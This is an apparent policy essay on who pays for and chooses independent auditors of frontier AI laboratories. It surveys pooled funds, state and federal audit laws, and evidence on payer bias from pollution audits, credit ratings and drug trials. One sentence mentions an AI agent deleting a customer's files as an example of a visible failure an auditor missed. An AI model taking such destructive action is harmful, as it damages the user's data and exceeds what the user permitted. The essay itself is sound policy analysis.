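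Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules that two American heart associations set for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected. By analogy, Goodfire could search OpenAI's models for faults and share the evidence, while an assessor with no stake in either laboratory interpreted it. This would use Goodfire's skills without asking the public to rely on its verdict.

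The work OpenAI has described for Goodfire already looks a lot like contract work, as Mowshowitz notes. Goodfire will use its own software to monitor training and find faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire is closer to a second-party checker here, whereas Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* nevertheless presents all four organisations as independent evaluators. Goodfire's conflicts of interest matter much less if readers treat it as a supplier of expert help than if they treat its findings as an independent opinion.

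There may also be less competition between evaluators than their number suggests. Juniper Ventures has invested in both Apollo and Goodfire, so two of OpenAI's four assessors share a backer. Eric Schmidt invested in Goodfire, and Schmidt Sciences, which he co-founded, supports METR. Shared backers make agreement between the assessors slightly less reassuring, though they do not make the assessors' conclusions wrong.

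### How the market's supporters can reply

One reply is that company rules can protect an auditor from its investors. Apollo Research has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The board has three directors now and plans to have six, so mission directors would hold a third of the seats at either size. They can raise concerns and may decide a close vote, but the other directors could outvote them unless the company's rules give them further powers.

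Reputation also offers some protection. A report is worth buying only if other people believe it, so a firm caught approving a dangerous model could lose all its clients at once. This works best when mistakes soon become visible, as when an AI agent deletes a customer's files and everyone can see that the auditor missed something. But an auditor that understates the risk of a rare catastrophe may collect fees for years before any sign of the error appears.

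Supporters can also fairly point out that nonprofit status doesn't prevent conflicts of interest, as METR's free tokens show. A profitable auditor could afford to lose a client or refuse bad terms, but only if it had enough other income, which a specialist with two main clients may not have.

It would be better if the company under review were not the one buying the audit. An insurer could choose the auditor and make a satisfactory report a condition of cover, or a group of large customers could require the same before signing a contract. The auditor would then get its next job by satisfying people who lose money when it is wrong. The laboratory would still have to give the auditor access, so this works only where the insurance or the contract is worth more to the laboratory than its secrecy.

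A law could give laboratories a stronger reason to grant auditors access. Freedman and Hadfield believe that the technical talent already exists and that what is missing is "a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation". They therefore support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license private verification organisations. Private firms would do the checking, but the government would need to create much of the demand for it.

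## The case for public funding, pooled funds and legal mandates

Supporters of public funding think too few people will buy audits, because the safety of AI models is a public good that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing.

Suppose an audit costs $1 million and reduces the expected harm from a new model by $20 million. If the laboratory would bear only 3 percent of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the audit is worth $600,000 to it, and a company run only for its shareholders won't buy one. The other $19.4 million of benefit is spread over so many people that none of them has enough at stake to pay for the audit. Donors fill part of the gap, though each would prefer that another donor paid. A single government will also tend to spend too little, because some of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

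Funding alone doesn't guarantee evaluators access either, since a company could refuse to show an unreleased model to even a well-funded METR. A law can make access a condition of doing business. It can also stop a company from shopping around for a lenient reviewer, by having someone else choose or by limiting the choice to auditors approved by a regulator. Because a law applies to every laboratory, a careful one doesn't fall behind by accepting scrutiny that its competitors avoid. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) argues on these grounds that compulsory audits should prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety.

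The main designs differ in who pays, who picks the reviewer and who receives the report. The table compares government institutes, a pooled fund and private auditors working under state rules. Private auditors have two rows because California made their audits voluntary in September 2026, while the Illinois legislature voted in May to require them.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the reviewer | Who receives the report | Can a laboratory refuse? |
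|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (UK AISI, CAISI) | Taxpayers | The government, whose own staff do the tests | The government, and usually the laboratory | Yes |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Laboratories, in proportion to their investment | The fund | Not specified | Yes, by not joining |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the company under audit | Usually the company under audit | The company under audit | Yes |
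| Illinois's SB 315 | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory and state officials; the public gets a summary | No |

None of the four both compels an audit and takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

### Government institutes

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before their public release, briefs British and allied policymakers, and has over £15 million in grant funding for outside research. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Coefficient Giving committed almost exactly the same amount in one grant to Resolution, the new alignment research organisation.

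The institute is only one part of a package that totals around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The largest share goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The biosecurity money may protect people from misuse of AI, but it doesn't pay anyone to check AI companies.

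A public institute has advantages as a tester. It can apply the same methods to several competing laboratories, and it can work with secret information about weapons that a private evaluator would rarely see. It needs no fees, so a harsh finding costs it no income. However, it relies on the laboratories for early access, and a company that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model.

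Company money also reaches the British government's programmes. OpenAI has contributed to the institute's Alignment Project, and Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million in model credits to the biosecurity initiative. That is more than the new money for UK AISI, though it is not cash. Neither gift pays for tests of the givers' own models, but ministers who rely on such gifts may be slower to offend the companies that give them.

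The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by agreement with the companies. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would establish CAISI in law. According to the summary of the draft in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), CAISI would carry out its own evaluations and license private organisations to audit laboratories. Licensing would let a small public body oversee much more checking than its own staff could do, and the companies would pay most of the cost.

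### A pooled fund paid for by laboratories

The AI Assessment Fund would still use the laboratories' money but remove the link between each company and its assessor. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, who proposed the fund in Tech Policy Press, take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection associations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into a system that now also covers cars and medical devices.

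Each laboratory would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be $9.5 million to $50 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the audit fees of large American companies. Even the smallest of these payments would probably cover a long, demanding audit of the company that made it, based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

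The fund would then choose the assessors and pay them. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience in attacking models' safeguards and good security of their own. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund could penalise companies that retaliated. An experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar arrangement, in which researchers assigned auditors at random and a central pool paid them.

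Under the formula, a laboratory that rents its computing power from a cloud company could pay very little even if it trained the largest models, because it may record the rent as an operating cost. Total spending on AI development, whether the company owned or rented its computers, would be a fairer basis.

A bigger difficulty is that joining would be voluntary. A laboratory that stayed out would save up to $50 million a year and avoid an assessor it hadn't chosen, while the public would still benefit from assessments of its competitors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They cite the Meridian Institute's independent management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but Meridian had already announced that it was closing when they wrote, and the AI Safety Fund may not last much longer.

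A compulsory levy would prevent companies from opting out. The American regulator of financial auditors already gets most of its budget from fees that listed companies have to pay. An AI levy would need a legislature's approval, but legislators have so far preferred to regulate auditors and leave companies to hire them.

### What California's two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates official recognition for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for them.

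The final text of the law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework", in effect from 1 January.

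Recognition will take longer, because the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, measurements and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for withdrawing recognition, for example after misleading statements, a conflict that impairs independence or a lapse in cybersecurity.

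SB 813 accepts the client-pays model. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Each organisation must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance or funding that could affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it says what it removed and why.

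AB 1405 is stricter because it applies to anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit". From 1 January 2029 they must be registered auditors, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether Anthropic had followed its framework would probably be covered. The law probably wouldn't cover METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

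The law bars an auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count. Auditors may not judge their own work, including any system or safeguard they materially helped to design or operate for the client. For example, if Apollo Research had helped OpenAI build a safeguard, it could not later carry out a covered audit of that safeguard. Staff who had real responsibility at the client company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before working on it.

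Moving from an auditor to a client is easier. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined in 2025 would have made them wait a year. An auditor who hopes to join a laboratory, where pay is often much higher, therefore still has a reason to please it.

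The auditor's report has to describe any deficiencies and any gaps in the evidence or access. But the company is the only party that must receive the report, so an honest audit that found alarming problems might never reach the public or the state. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not punish employees who report them.

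The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they comply with their own profession's standards, the law deems them to have met its requirements on independence and report content. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This arrangement spares firms from following two overlapping sets of rules, but the accountancy rules were written for a profession with little experience of AI models.

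Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but that cost could be high. The state agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A global accountancy firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might stop doing audits. The law sets only a maximum, so the state could charge less and pay the difference from general taxation.

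### Who supported the laws and who opposed them

Fathom, the nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, sponsored California's SB 813. It has promoted the same idea in other states, and Fathom (2026) welcomed a Virginia law in April that tells a legislative commission to study a framework for verification organisations. Supporters of the California bill included the philanthropic Omidyar Network, which liked that the state would set the outcomes it wanted and independent experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thought standards that experts could update would last longer than technical requirements written into a statute.

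These groups were supporting a more ambitious bill than the one that passed. The July 2026 version would have created a commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to show they did better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not understand AI in fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. McNerney removed the commission and both standards on 24 August.

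The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. BSA (2026) argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. It also complained that the bill set no minimum level of experience and did not require anyone to validate an applicant's methods. The criticism is fair, although BSA's members would mostly prefer not to be audited. State recognition will impress customers and courts, but much of its worth will depend on criteria that don't yet exist.

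BSA also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit against a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Companies might therefore buy audits to protect themselves in court. For supporters of auditing, that is an advantage because it creates some demand for audits, which the law doesn't require.

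The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and met no opposition in the final Senate vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). OpenAI, a member of BSA, endorsed it ten days later, the day Newsom signed it. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, also backed AB 1405 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI would still prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with one national standard for assessors' qualifications, security and access.

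Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". California's record gives some reason for caution. An early version of its 2025 transparency law for frontier developers would have required a yearly independent audit, with results reported to the Attorney General, but legislators removed the requirement. Bills on companion chatbots and health care also lost their audit requirements. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that no bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law in the state. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to supply those rules.

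### Compulsory checks in Illinois, Europe and Congress

Illinois has moved to require independent audits, a step California avoided. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker indicated he would sign, covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, and must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed. The auditor reports important failures, assesses the company's internal controls and discloses any conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

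This solves the problem of access better than the problem of who chooses the auditor. A laboratory still hires its own auditor and can replace one it finds too strict. It would gain less from doing so if the state could compare both auditors' full reports and officials had the expertise to notice when the second was more lenient.

The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would narrow the choice further. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. CAISI would receive the results, refer possible violations for enforcement and suspend auditors that broke the rules. An auditor would have to satisfy a regulator as well as its client. But if only three or four organisations qualified, CAISI might hesitate to suspend any of them.

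Europe relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press notes that the code specifies when independent assessments are required. Signatories must have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The company appoints the evaluator and includes the available reports in its submission to the European AI Office. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it also excuses companies from independent testing because of a shortage they could help to end.

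Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, according to the news outlet Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it comes closest to removing the company's choice of reviewer.

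Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for much of this. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to experiment first. By June 2026 Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a qualified third party to test the largest ones for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called for legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and for government power to block risky training.

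In the framework it published with the June essay, Anthropic also calls for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and for "government funding or arranging pooled funding" so that they don't depend on any one company. Evaluators would read the unredacted risk report and publish their own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The company could block publication only of confidential information. This goes well beyond California's laws, under which an auditor may take the company's fee and give its report only to the company.

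### Who pays to write the standards

Companies can influence an audit years before it begins by helping to write the standard it will use. Most standards bodies have modest budgets. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, gets most of its income from national standards bodies' subscriptions and sales of its documents. The experts who write its standards are paid by their employers, not by ISO.

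The cost of taking part in a standards committee is mostly staff time. If an expert costs an employer $300,000 a year and spends a third of that year reading drafts, answering comments and travelling to meetings, the seat costs $100,000. At that rate, a large AI company can fill ten seats for $1 million, while the $328,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the AI Standards Lab in 2025 would pay for about three. Committees usually try to reach consensus, so formal votes matter less than who writes the first draft and who is still there when the committee settles the details.

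In opposing SB 813, BSA asked California to rely on international bodies such as ISO, whose joint committee on AI has published more than 20 standards. There are good reasons to do this, since the committees have broad expertise and shared standards would spare auditors from learning a different one for each country. But it would also shift decisions to committees where companies can usually afford more seats than their critics can.

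Public money could make participation in standard-setting more equal. The EU gives grants to organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in European standard-setting. A similar grant for AI could pay safety researchers to attend meetings for several years, since a newcomer who comes to one meeting is unlikely to change much. Donors could pay for this without waiting for a government, and could fund drafts that no company has a reason to write, as AVERI's donors did with AEF-1. They could also pay to make finished standards free to read, so that outsiders could check whether an audit had followed one.

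SB 813 gives California a chance to try this. The Government Operations Agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers are essential because outsiders know too little about how these companies train and monitor their models. Their employers will pay them to attend, but the law makes no provision for paying the other members.

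### Capture, delay and political control

Critics worry that the industry will capture whatever body is supposed to supervise it, and an early version of SB 813 shows why. It would have let private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to be a certifier. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed their plans. If several certifiers had competed for clients, the one with the easiest test would have had the most valuable product, because it would have let developers gain protection from lawsuits most easily.

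Legislators weakened that protection and then removed it, after opposition from business groups and lawyers who represent injured consumers. The episode is evidence of both the danger and how public lawmaking can deal with it, because the committee published the sponsor's interest and opponents could object before anything became law. A contract between a laboratory and its evaluator does not go through this kind of public review.

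Some people also suspect that laboratories asking for regulation want rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Laws can reduce this risk by applying only to the largest developers, as Illinois's does with a revenue threshold. It is harder to prevent a regulator from depending on laboratories for its staff and technical knowledge. Paying its staff more and giving it its own computing power would help, and both cost public money.

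Delay is a more immediate problem. McNerney put forward the first AI version of SB 813 in March 2025, the state's criteria are due almost three years later, and auditors do not have to register until 2029. Laboratories may replace their best models several times before then. According to Transformer, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A pooled fund could begin as soon as the companies agreed, and a government can give an existing institute more money in a single budget. Legislators could also start now with a simple duty to give evaluators access, and add detailed audit rules later.

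Public money brings political control. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists growing the country's AI companies and keeping the country safe from threats among the headline aims of Britain's October package. A minister who wants a laboratory to open a London office has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Governments can also change an institute's priorities quickly. In 2025, the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

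An institute would be harder to pressure if it had a budget fixed for several years and a legal right to publish its findings. Splitting appointments among several officials or bodies also helps. When the youth-led advocacy group Encode objected that the governor would appoint most of California's proposed commission, McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each. Private evaluators are another safeguard, since a government that lost interest in a danger could cut its own institute's budget but not the donations that METR receives.

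## Does the payer change the findings? Evidence from other industries

The case for independent funding depends on the claim that reviewers report differently when the company under review does not pay them. Economists and medical researchers have tested this claim in industries that have used outside reviewers for much longer than AI has. Studies of pollution audits and drug trials mostly support it. The evidence on bond ratings is mixed, partly because a rating agency that works for a company may also learn more about the company.

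### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and its regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the system produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors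 were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system as a control group. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
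2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced, typically about ten days later, to repeat 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where it would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

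Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the control group. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with separate measurements of the same pollutants.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for soot and dust particles. Auditors reported only 7 percent of control factories as over the limit, but the re-checks found 59 percent over it. Suspiciously, 73 percent of the auditors' figures were also just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the re-checks.

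The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and closed about 70 percent of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' soot and dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks.

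The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than in the control factories. This estimate is much less certain than the one for honest reporting. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extremely dirty control factories.

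Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Accurate audits probably changed behaviour mainly among the worst polluters because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just over the limit.

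### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment cannot show how much independent payment achieved by itself, because every factory in the treatment group got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some not to work without the others. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could bribe its auditor, or the auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work.

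When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started, so something else may have contributed. But the jump suggests that rewarding accuracy helped even after the factories had stopped choosing and paying their auditors. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped. In the control group, auditors became more accurate if one of their factories there had recently been re-checked.

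The results therefore support combining assigned auditors, independent pay and re-checks more strongly than they support donations. If a donor pays METR's salaries, METR doesn't need a laboratory's fee, but nobody routinely repeats its tests or pays it more for being right. To copy what worked in Gujarat, a pooled fund for AI audits would have to spend some of its money on repeating tests.

The reform was cheap compared with AI evaluation. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

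### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

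When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer most needed a better rating. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

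Because Moody's was rating the same bonds, a general change in the economy or in bond quality can't explain the result. But the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. A later study of the same two changes, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer.

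Both studies could be partly right, since an agency might learn more from a client and also give that client the benefit of the doubt. The possibility that AI evaluators would learn more from laboratories that pay them is a serious argument for allowing such payment. The argument is less persuasive because evaluators can get information in other ways. METR has studied unpublished data from Anthropic without taking a fee, and a law can require a company to open its records to an auditor regardless of who pays.

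Evidence from a later period supports critics of the client-pays model. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. In its example, a $2.25 billion credit line for Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost up to $225,000 more a year. An impartial rating agency should ignore this difference because it comes from the loan contract, not Disney's finances.

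The agencies seemed to take the cost of a downgrade into account. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower per quarter, a 26 percent reduction from the average. The effect was stronger for clients who were potentially more profitable.

Companies choose their own loan contracts, so this was not an experiment. A confident company might accept a contract with heavy penalties for a downgrade because it expects to do well. To reduce this problem, Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, after its terms had been fixed. They also found the same reluctance to downgrade when they looked at companies that had been hit by a collapse in commodity prices and had little chance of hiding their trouble from the agencies.

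S&P and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that bias weakened afterwards in the loan market they studied. Punishing a reviewer years later may do little to reduce bias if the same clients still pay its fees.

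The banks that made the loans noticed the problem and charged borrowers more when a downgrade would be costly. Investors who later bought the loans did not ask for the same compensation. Disclosing who paid for a review may similarly protect expert readers much better than the public. A regulator might discount an AI evaluation that the laboratory paid for, while a customer who reads a headline about it probably would not.

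Charging investors instead does not make the ratings neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investors' own preferences were likely to bias the ratings they paid for, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors could counteract this. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Because the study included only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of who pays from Egan-Jones's skill. Still, the result suggests that skill can matter as much as the source of money, which should make supporters of donor funding cautious.

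### Drug and device studies

Drug and medical device companies pay for much of the research on these products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the independent studies found that the product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings. The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions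 as low.

Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies looked about as sound as the others and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A careful reader could therefore have checked the usual signs of quality and missed the bias. This is a problem for OpenAI's argument that readers can judge the evidence themselves if they know exactly how an evaluator tested a model.

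The review cannot prove that sponsorship caused the favourable results, because companies may choose to test better drugs or compare them with weaker ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials paid for by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three that others paid for.

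Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved. It was the most effective drug in 67 percent of the trials that involved its maker and in 39 percent of those that did not.

Most of this gap came from unpublished trials. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom included unpublished trials. Dose, trial length and patient characteristics made little difference, though sponsors may have influenced the design in ways the records do not show. The payer can therefore distort what the public knows even if every trial is honest.

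Medicine has a partial remedy. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before starting. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after this rule began, though other practices changed at the same time, so the rule may not be the only cause. A public register of AI evaluations would cost little compared with the evaluations themselves and would show how many a laboratory had commissioned but never published.

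### Company audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies pay for their own audits, but they cannot choose the regulator that oversees their auditors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company.

The Act let companies keep paying their auditors but gave the job of hiring and overseeing them to a committee of independent directors, so managers no longer chose who checked their accounts. It also restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

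The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. Most of its money comes from a yearly levy on listed companies, roughly in proportion to the market value of their shares. The SEC approves its budget. A company can't reduce its levy by getting a more lenient inspection of its auditor, or refuse to pay because it dislikes the result.

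This levy pays for checks on the auditors, like the re-checks in Gujarat, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Legislators could adopt the same arrangement for AI without first deciding who should pay evaluators. An AI levy would need more protection from political pressure, however. Thousands of companies share the cost of the American board, so none matters much to its budget, but if five laboratories shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the money.

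It is harder to say how much the Act improved audits. It changed several rules for listed companies across the country within a few years, just after scandals that would have made many directors and auditors more careful anyway. Comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of the levy or the inspections, and there was no control group like Gujarat's. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues did not think the Act had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, and they knew of no other reform that had. The Act is better evidence that a compulsory levy can work in practice than that it makes findings more accurate.

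### When reputation restrains paid reviewers

Some evidence from Gujarat supports the idea that paid reviewers stay honest to protect their reputations. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had chosen and paid under the old system. Fifteen of the firms under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. But the most accurate firms reported close to the true levels, while the least accurate was off by 1.5 standard deviations.

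More accurate firms also seemed to earn more per audit. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12 percent more than one at the 25th, although with only 17 firms the true difference could be zero. Factories that hired the more accurate firm also had about 22 percent fewer costly penalties.

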